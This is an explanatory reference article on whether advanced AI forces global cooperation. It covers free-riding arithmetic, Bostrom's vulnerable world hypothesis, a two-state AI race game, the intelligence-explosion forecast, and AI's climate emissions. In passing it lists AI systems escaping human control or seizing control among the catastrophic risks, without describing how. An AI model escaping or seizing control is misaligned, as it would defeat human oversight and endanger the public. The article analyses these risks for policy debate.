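# Does advanced AI require global cooperation, and can governments achieve it in time?

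## What does it mean to say that AI forces the world to cooperate?

People who claim that artificial intelligence (AI) forces the world to cooperate generally argue that the most capable AI systems create dangers that cross borders, and that no government can keep those dangers out by its own laws. They conclude that governments will have to act together, even on problems they have never settled, such as arms races, climate change and the division of wealth. Most versions of the claim concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date. Many also cover transformative AI, meaning future systems that would change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and in less time.

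Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on whether loosening AI rules can lead to global stability, points out that a company can monitor, update or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone can copy, modify and redeploy published weights. If such a model helps people make biological weapons, a neighbouring country gains little by banning it, because the country's safety depends on what a foreign company and a foreign regulator decide.

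Scientists have publicly concluded that AI forces the world to cooperate. In September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Venice to discuss AI safety. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers across the world, makes the much weaker claim that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than single companies or countries. A coalition need not include the whole world, and cooperation can often be the better option without being forced.

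The word "forces" is also ambiguous. It may mean that cooperation is necessary, or that the necessity will bring cooperation about. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) raises this point about a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in which he finds the word "we" more than 400 times. Chesterman objects that showing why "we" need global governance of AI does not explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create it.

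### Three forms of the claim

People who make the claim can mean at least three things by it. The division that follows, and its names, are this reference's own.

The worsening claim is that AI makes an existing global problem worse, so that states can no longer leave it unsolved. Biological weapons, for example, have been a problem for decades, and AI would increase the number of people able to make them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report by the research organisation RAND, among other sources, suggesting that large language models may lower the barriers to making these weapons, and it makes its conclusion conditional on that. Someone who doubts the worsening claim can argue that AI adds little to the problem, or that domestic measures would remove what it adds.

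The more demanding precondition claim is that states must settle an old problem before they can agree on AI. The usual example is the division of wealth between countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the difficulty of reaching consensus and the lack of finance in developing countries as parts of one task, and proposes AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks. One of its models is the UN climate convention, with its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states take part but their duties differ. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains why distribution matters to an agreement. Poorer states may fear that safety requirements will slow their development, as they feared emission limits would, and their governments can hardly set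 distribution aside on the promise of abundance later. Neither work goes as far as the strict precondition claim. A fund or a say in decisions might satisfy a government that still thinks the world's wealth is unjustly divided. The strict claim would be refuted by a single effective AI agreement between states that still disagree about climate and wealth.

According to the resemblance claim, AI poses a new problem of the same kind as those humanity has failed to solve. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, quotes a statement from the same year in which leading scientists and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for including more countries may be that a regime has to be global to work, as with climate and pandemic preparedness. If AI is like climate change, the record of climate diplomacy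 is evidence of how likely AI diplomacy is to succeed. The resemblance claim does not imply that anyone must fix the climate first.

It is debatable how closely AI resembles climate change. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* notes that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in national rivalry. Chesterman adds that climate change is slow and the science fairly settled, while AI moves fast and there is no consensus about it. These differences make cooperation harder to achieve on AI than on climate change.

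### Free-riding, in numbers

In a collective action problem, each party gains by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. A party free-rides when it benefits from others' restraint or spending but does not contribute itself. The problem typically arises with public goods. A good is public if one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from benefiting from it, as with a stable climate.

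Suppose that ten countries can each spend $1 billion on making AI safer, and that every billion spent gives each of the ten a benefit worth $0.3 billion. If all ten pay, each receives 10 × 0.3 = $3 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. If one country holds back while the other nine pay, it receives 9 × 0.3 = $2.7 billion and spends nothing, so it gains $0.7 billion more than if it had paid. The other nine gain only $1.7 billion each. Whatever the others do, a country that stops paying saves $1 billion and loses only $0.3 billion in benefits. If every government reasons like this, none of them pays and none of them gains anything.

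More generally, let *N* be the number of countries and *b* the benefit that each gets from one contribution, and set the cost of contributing at 1. The trap exists when

*bN* > 1 > *b* > 0.

The left-hand part means that a contribution is worth more to the group than it costs, and the middle part means that the country making it gets back less than that cost.

If only four countries contributed, each would gain 4 × 0.3 − 1 = $0.2 billion. They would be better off than if nobody contributed, even though the other six would benefit without paying, but any one of the four would gain more by leaving. If one large country valued its own contribution at more than it cost (*b* above 1 for that country), it would contribute regardless of what the others did. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some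 AI safety in this way, for their own reasons, but warn that their uncoordinated decisions can also speed up a race.

A national government can overcome free-riding by collecting taxes, but no world government exists to do the same. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a 2016 paper by the economist Scott Barrett, reports his finding that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it fairly easy to coordinate, meaning to act alike when each already wants to match the others. An agreement to forgo a profitable or militarily useful technology would need enforcement, unlike an agreement on a common plug.

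Companies face the same incentives. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that surveyed 272 experts, said that developers keep the profits of being first while society shares the harm, so they rush and spend too little on safety. This remark is not a finding of the panel, but it is the textbook account of an externality, and Blomquist and colleagues give much the same one. Rival states face a worse problem than free-riding, because a government that spends on safety may fear that its competitor will put the same money into offensive AI. In the ten-country example, a country that pays while others hold back loses only its money, but in an arms race it may also lose its security.

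### Which kind of public good is AI safety?

Some global public goods are much easier to supply than others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts them by whose effort decides the outcome. The *Resources* essay *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* explains the scheme, using an asteroid, a disease and the climate as examples.

If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, one successful deflection would save everybody. A single capable country would have enough reason to pay for it, so cooperation would be unnecessary. This is a "single best effort" problem. Eradicating smallpox depended on the "weakest link". The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the work of every other country would have failed. But each country had a reason to do its part as long as the others did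 theirs, because eradication let them all stop vaccinating, which was costly and risky. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on "aggregate effort". Only total emissions matter, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others, and if only a few act, carbon-intensive industry may move elsewhere. The essay ranks this kind of effort as the hardest to supply.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the scheme to AI and find all three kinds in it. Dangerous capabilities that anyone can copy are most like smallpox. If nine developers keep a model that could help with biological weapons behind safeguards and a tenth publishes the weights of a similar one, the nine have achieved little. The same would hold for a system that escaped human control. Far fewer parties need to cooperate than with smallpox, because only a handful of countries drive frontier development, and the weakest link is at present the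 least careful frontier developer rather than the poorest state. But a developer that cuts corners may win a market, whereas no country stood to profit from keeping smallpox.

AI safety standards resemble limits on carbon emissions. They are more valuable when more countries apply them, and developers may move to countries with laxer rules, as carbon-intensive industries may.

Research offers the best hope for those who think global cooperation is unnecessary. Like the asteroid mission, a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would need only one team to succeed. But unlike the mission, it would protect people only where developers used it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the concern that some AI incidents will persist even though established practice could prevent them. The owner of a breakthrough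 may also hesitate to share it, because research that makes systems safer often makes them more capable too. A best-effort problem can therefore become a weakest-link problem when the breakthrough has to be shared and adopted.

The claim is therefore too broad when applied to AI as a whole. Some AI risks may well require cooperation, while others need only competent national law. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends sorting the issues by the type of cooperation problem they pose and building a targeted regime for each, partly because states have less to bargain over when the subject is narrower. Its example is autonomous weapons.

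### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Even states that want to cooperate may do so too late because of the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) questions whether the UN's new bodies, including a scientific panel on AI, can keep up. Politics can also widen the gap by undoing existing rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but ended when the administration changed.

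A related difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough about its effects. Once they do, other technologies and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol and air pollution. By the time everyone knew about them, whole societies depended on the car.

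Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) calls the Collingridge dilemma, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem and still not know what to prohibit.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict anything can't tell how much to spend on it. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge comes in degrees. For example, the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908.

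The historical record partly supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that examines about forty years of experience, concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but seldom disabling. It says civil aviation and nuclear power became safe despite imperfect knowledge of how they might fail. They did so because relatively few, technically competent organisations ran them, engineers built in layers of redundant protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict control as such. The article is less hopeful about diffuse and weakly defined technologies, including AI. The name of such a technology covers many different activities, so rules based on the name tend to cover too much or too little.

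Frontier AI fits neither group neatly. Like nuclear power, it depends on a small number of organisations. Chesterman writes that chokepoints such as computing power and model development are concentrated in a few firms in a few jurisdictions. But unlike nuclear power, frontier AI lacks agreement on strict control. According to Chesterman, companies increasingly accept the idea of regulation but oppose specific proposals. International rules are also difficult because negotiating them can take years, so talks have to begin years before the evidence is complete.

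### What counts as an international institution

From here on, "international institution" means any lasting arrangement through which states, or bodies that work across borders, set or check expectations about one another's conduct. This includes treaties, UN bodies, groups such as the G7, organisations that write technical standards, and bilateral channels such as a hotline between two capitals. A narrower definition would leave out most of what exists for AI, because the international response is, as Chesterman notes, overwhelmingly non-binding. It would also rule out by definition the view that informal arrangements can achieve the cooperation needed. But the broad definition also covers a yearly meeting that has no effect on anyone, so the existence of institutions is poor evidence of cooperation.

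Two questions remain. The first is whether avoiding the harms of advanced AI requires states to cooperate, and how many of them, or whether national law, a few leading powers or better technology would be enough. The second is whether governments can achieve that cooperation in time, before the harm occurs or the technology becomes too entrenched to change. Answering yes to one does not settle the other, because cooperation may be necessary and still come too late, while an agreement that governments could reach in time may be unnecessary, or even dangerous if it gives too much power to those who enforce it.

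## Why would advanced AI make global cooperation necessary?

The case that states must cooperate to avoid the harms of advanced AI is strongest when it rests on five premises:

1. If AI development continues, it will eventually make a catastrophe likely unless somebody prevents it.
2. No state can keep itself safe from that catastrophe by its own efforts.
3. Without an agreement, states will continue anyway, because each of them fears falling behind.
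4. The danger will develop faster than states can negotiate, so they cannot wait until everybody sees it.
5. The cooperation that would prevent the catastrophe would do less harm than the catastrophe itself.

If all five are true, governments should start cooperating before the danger is obvious. But each could be false on its own. If states could protect themselves, good national policy would be enough. If the danger grew slowly, cooperation would still be necessary but could wait.

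### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In a widely cited paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that technology could make a catastrophe likely and that states acting separately could not prevent it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it once it was drawn. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

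Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. A small fraction of people would want to destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and in a large population they would be enough to destroy hundreds. Bostrom would also count civilisation as vulnerable if the weapon were harder to make, such as a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could produce in a year and that would kill billions after a single release.

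Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which he says has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at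 great personal sacrifice.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they differ in how much cooperation between states would help:

| Type | How disaster comes about | Bostrom's example | What states would have to do together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Make sure that every state polices its own territory |
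| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating capability | "Safe first strike", where whoever attacks first survives | Restrain one another, though only a few states may be involved |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | "Worse global warming" | Limit the damage everywhere and prevent free-riding |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and its users cause a disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment destroys the planet | Little, because well-coordinated states would make the same mistake |

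AI could produce more than one of these dangers. Bostrom lists it with biological weapons and drone swarms among the technologies that might give states a strong incentive to cause destruction. If AI helps people make pathogens, it could also create something like "easy nukes". But if an AI disaster came from an honest scientific error that every government would have made, it would not support the case for cooperation, because the remedy would be better research.

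Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The premise that AI will make a catastrophe likely is therefore a serious possibility, but it has not been shown to be true.

The urn metaphor may also make technology look more random than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, identify the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. He compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who needs to know which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail, but not every part in detail. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that such a map would be least reliable when it was most useful. Ćirković replies that experts have often called things impossible that later became routine, but he concedes that this does not show the problem can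 be solved. Even with a perfect map, states would still need to cooperate if one of them saw an advantage in a technology marked as dangerous.

### Would the remedy be worse than the danger?

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. He thinks stopping invention altogether would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing motives would have to work on almost everybody. He thinks even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because for some weapons one such person would be enough.

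That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time, and officers intervene if they see something suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. Since one unpoliced territory could be enough for a disaster, no state could be allowed to opt out. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Policing would not stop governments from attacking one another, so some vulnerabilities would also require global governance. Under the hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could provide it.

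Worldwide surveillance and enforcement could be worse than the danger they are meant to prevent, and Bostrom himself lists many of the reasons. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because no independent state would remain to try an alternative. A system that governments built but kept in reserve would still be dangerous, since later rulers could switch it on. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He suggests that requiring several independent parties to consent to each use might make the system harder to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

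Ćirković adds that surveillance could increase the number of people it is meant to catch, because he thinks totalitarian rule radicalises people. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death and invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common it is. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's rather than as a refutation.

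People who share the same values can reasonably disagree about whether a surveillance regime is worth the risk of tyranny, because nobody has measured the probabilities involved. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the regime would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 2%, and that a lasting world tyranny would be half as bad as devastation. The regime would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 16 percentage points. If it instead cut the chance of devastation from 1% to 0.2%, the limit would be 1.6 points.

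The objection is much weaker against narrower measures. Bostrom's panopticon is meant to protect against every possible black ball, including those nobody has thought of. An agreement on frontier AI would have a single target, and few organisations develop frontier systems, so inspectors might need to visit data centres but not private homes. This advantage would shrink if ordinary computers became able to run dangerous models, since governments would have to watch far more people.

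### A century of progress in a decade

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until the danger is clear and still cooperate in time. Diplomats have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections and settle the details, and by the time they persuade one reluctant state, another may have changed its mind. AI may leave them even less time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into about a decade.

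To show what this would be like, they imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months later. The first astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. Governments would have founded the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

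Tenfold faster technological progress would be a problem because human thought and institutions would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advances at the usual pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed procedures also slow institutions down. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

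The forecast depends on how fast research effort would grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold a year, while the computing power available to run such models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of the same ability grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI did as much research as humans do, total research effort would therefore start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

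More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from economics:

*growth rate of technology* = *α* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as ideas became harder to find. Over ten years, this amounts to 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly a 620-fold increase.

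In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The conclusion would therefore still follow even if the growth estimates were far too high. The scenario also doesn't include a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of such a loop at roughly even.

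It is more doubtful whether thinking can replace experiments. A million brilliant AI biologists would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial. In the interview *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), MacAskill mentions how long it takes to build something like the Large Hadron Collider. He and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They allow for bottlenecks by requiring ten times more research effort. This still leaves a wide margin, but the factor of ten is a judgement rather than a measurement. They also point out that rapid progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine lagged behind. This supports their forecast more than it supports the argument for cooperation, because a century of progress in pure mathematics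 would create far fewer emergencies for governments than a century of progress in biology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to raise a series of "grand challenges", which they define as developments whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. These challenges include AI systems that seize control, new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Each would be hard to handle on its own, and governments might face several at once.

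Many of the challenges raised by advanced AI do not require global cooperation. A country can make its own laws to prevent its leader from building a robot army that obeys nobody else. It can also stockpile protective equipment against engineered pathogens and install lamps that kill germs indoors, whatever its neighbours do. But rules on the use of space resources would achieve little unless the leading countries accepted them, because the first country to exploit those resources could turn a temporary technological lead into an enormous material one. Rules to prevent races to build dangerous technology would also need the leading countries' acceptance. MacAskill and Moorhouse include world government among the challenges too, because AI could help its constitution last for an extremely long time, even if it was a bad one.

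### A race between two states

An example from the Manhattan Project helps test the premise that states will continue despite the danger. The project's physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could put a leading developer in the same position.

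Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although they could each have had 3 by showing restraint.

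Now let any race, by one state or both, end with probability *p* in a catastrophe that is worth 0 to both. The expected payoffs, with state A's first, are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4(1 − *p*) |
| **A races** | 4(1 − *p*), 0 | 1 − *p*, 1 − *p* |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4(1 − *p*) by racing. Restraint is better when

3 > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.25.

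Above that level of risk, mutual restraint is stable, because neither state gains by breaking it. But mutual racing is also stable. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 − *p* by racing, so it races unless catastrophe is certain. At a risk of 40%, for example, two restrained states get 3 each and two racing states get 0.6 each, yet neither racing state gains by stopping alone.

Which outcome they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is A's better choice when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). At a risk of 30%, A has to be about 78% sure that B will show restraint. That threshold falls to 50% at a risk of 40%, and to 33% at a risk of 50%. Verification could therefore make a large difference, even without punishment, by giving each state better reason to trust the other.

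The outcome also depends on what each state believes about the risk. Suppose A puts it at 40% and B at 10%. B then expects 3.6 from racing alone, which is more than 3, so it will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, despite its fears. One state that doubts the risk is therefore enough to end the arrangement, even if that state is wrong. Agreement about the risk does not help if both states think it is small. At Bostrom's 1%, racing alone would be worth 3.96, also more than 3.

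States would gain from mutual restraint at any level of risk, even zero, but the kind of cooperation they need changes at 25%. Below that level, an agreement has to be enforced against states that would profit from cheating, which Barrett found states struggle to do. Above it, states have to coordinate, which he found fairly easy. Scientific work that convinced both governments that the risk was high could therefore make cooperation easier.

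Some of the game's results depend on its simplifying assumptions. For example, it treats a race by one state as no less risky than a race by two. If stopping alone made a catastrophe much less likely, and falling behind were not as bad as a catastrophe, a state might sensibly stop without any agreement. The game also has only one round. If it were repeated, each state could punish a breach by racing later, so restraint could last even with no risk of catastrophe if both states cared enough about the future. But the threat of punishment would not work if the first race gave the winner a permanent lead.

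States could also change the payoffs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise that whichever wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. In the two-state game, if a state that raced alone had to hand over slightly more than 1 of its 4 points, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did. But once a state had won, it would have no reason to keep the promise, so the promise would have to be made binding beforehand.

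### Cooperation one issue at a time

Even if all five premises were true, states would not have to settle their older disputes before agreeing on AI. Bostrom says the global governance he has in mind must be able to prevent great-power wars and control the most dangerous technologies, but need not make states cooperate on many other issues. He also suggests starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely, for instance by tracking key biological materials and raising laboratory safety standards worldwide.

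The main objection to the precondition claim is that rivals have reached narrow agreements while their wider conflicts remained unresolved. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop all nuclear tests except those underground, although the Cold War went on for decades. The Outer Space Treaty also dates from the Cold War, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. Bostrom credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine states. None of these agreements required the parties to trust each other in general or to agree on how to divide the world's wealth. Each government only had to prefer the agreement to having none on that subject.

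A defender of the precondition claim could reply that these agreements did not address the most important matter, the superpowers' own arsenals. The superpowers kept building weapons after 1963, and their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Bostrom takes the slow progress of nuclear disarmament as evidence that, without strong global governance, the world cannot solve even its most obvious collective action problem. Limits on frontier AI might resemble disarmament more than a test ban, because they would restrict what gives a state its advantage.

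This reply shows that a narrow agreement may achieve too little, but not that a wider settlement has to come first. The superpowers agreed on some limits to their arsenals while they were still enemies. Discussing only AI prevents governments from offering each other concessions on trade or climate in return, but they can link subjects when it helps without having to resolve them all. Anyone defending the precondition claim would have to name a particular dispute and explain how it would block an AI agreement. Distrust over letting foreign inspectors into military data centres could plausibly do so, but it is much less obvious how a dispute over carbon emissions would.

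## Does AI make it necessary to solve climate change?

AI contributes to climate change, but at its present scale it doesn't contribute enough to make solving the problem necessary if it wasn't already. Climate diplomacy is more useful as a precedent for cooperation on AI, because governments have spent over thirty years trying to overcome free-riding on a global scale.

### How much AI adds to emissions

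Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of a 2025 International Energy Agency (IEA) report. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as the 945 TWh the agency forecast a year earlier. The IEA expects data centres' share of the world's electricity use to rise from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% in 2030.

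Data centres' share of carbon dioxide emissions is smaller than their share of electricity use, because much of the world's carbon dioxide comes from engines, furnaces and boilers rather than power stations. The IEA's *AI and climate change* attributes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to data centres' electricity, or 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes that come from burning fuel. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. These figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video streaming, so AI's share is smaller, although the 180 million tonnes exclude backup generators. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that US greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. That is nearly three quarters of what all the world's data centres emit in a year.

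AI can also reduce emissions. It can find methane leaks, plan better routes for vehicles and control heating so that a building uses about 10% less energy. The IEA estimates that such applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is four times the emissions it projects for data centres in its Base Case and three times those in its high-growth scenario.

The estimate of the savings is much less certain than the estimate of the emissions. According to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the Base Case follows current regulations and the industry's own projections for servers, and companies are already building many of the data centres. The savings depend on businesses and households widely adopting existing AI applications, but many lack the data, equipment or skills, and the IEA sees no momentum that would ensure adoption. Some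 savings could also be lost, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains and buses. But the estimate could also be too low, because it excludes any breakthrough that AI might bring about. Even a quarter of the estimated savings would offset all of data centres' emissions in the Base Case.

AI may also raise emissions by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could add between 1% and 4% to world energy demand in 2035. At today's ratio of emissions to energy, an extra 4% would add about 1,400 million tonnes of emissions, enough to cancel the savings.

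All of these effects are small beside the cuts that governments have failed to promise, so climate change would be almost as hard to solve if nobody had invented AI. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which summarises the latest assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. To keep warming as close to 1.5°C as is still possible, it would have to cut them by 45% by 2035, but existing pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, leaving a gap of 17–20 billion tonnes a year. AI's potential savings would close 7% or 8% of that gap, while the expected growth in data centres' emissions would widen it by about 1%.

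### If AI made the economy grow much faster

The IEA's figures assume a fairly modest boost to growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might compress a century of progress into a decade. If it did, and output grew accordingly, the IEA's figures would be far too low.

Emissions equal economic output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. World output has been growing by roughly 3% a year, while emissions have grown an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, so emissions per unit of output have been falling by about 2% a year. If AI raised growth to 10% a year and emissions per unit of output kept falling at the same rate, emissions would double in less than ten years. To achieve the 45% cut by 2035, the world would have to reduce emissions per unit of output by about 14% a year, compared with 9% if output kept growing at 3%.

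But the rate of improvement would probably increase, because AI that speeds up research in general should also speed up clean energy research. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) notes that renewable capacity has already grown three times faster than expected since 2015, and solar power seven times faster. AI might also make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's best scenario requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is achievable.

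Whether cleaner technology would arrive in time depends on how quickly it can be built, as well as invented. Solar farms need land, permits and grid connections, which AI researchers cannot supply. The data-centre boom shows on a small scale that companies in a hurry take the power they can get soonest, even if it is dirty. Connecting to the grid is slow in the United States, so developers there are planning their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas could power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. The claim that AI will worsen climate change is therefore plausible if AI causes explosive growth, but it is weak on present trends.

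Even then, governments could deal with much of the direct effect without a global agreement. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data centres' electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Each could require new data centres to run on clean power. It would be harder to limit emissions from the extra factories, flights and buildings a much richer world would want, but that is the existing climate problem on a larger scale.

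### Could climate disputes block an agreement on AI?

Solving climate change would be a precondition for cooperation on AI only if disagreement about emissions prevented governments from agreeing on AI. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* lists several obstacles to a binding AI treaty, but disputes over emissions are not among them. The obstacles include competition between the United States and China, differences between national regulations, slow diplomacy and the fear that limits on AI would stop poorer countries from catching up.

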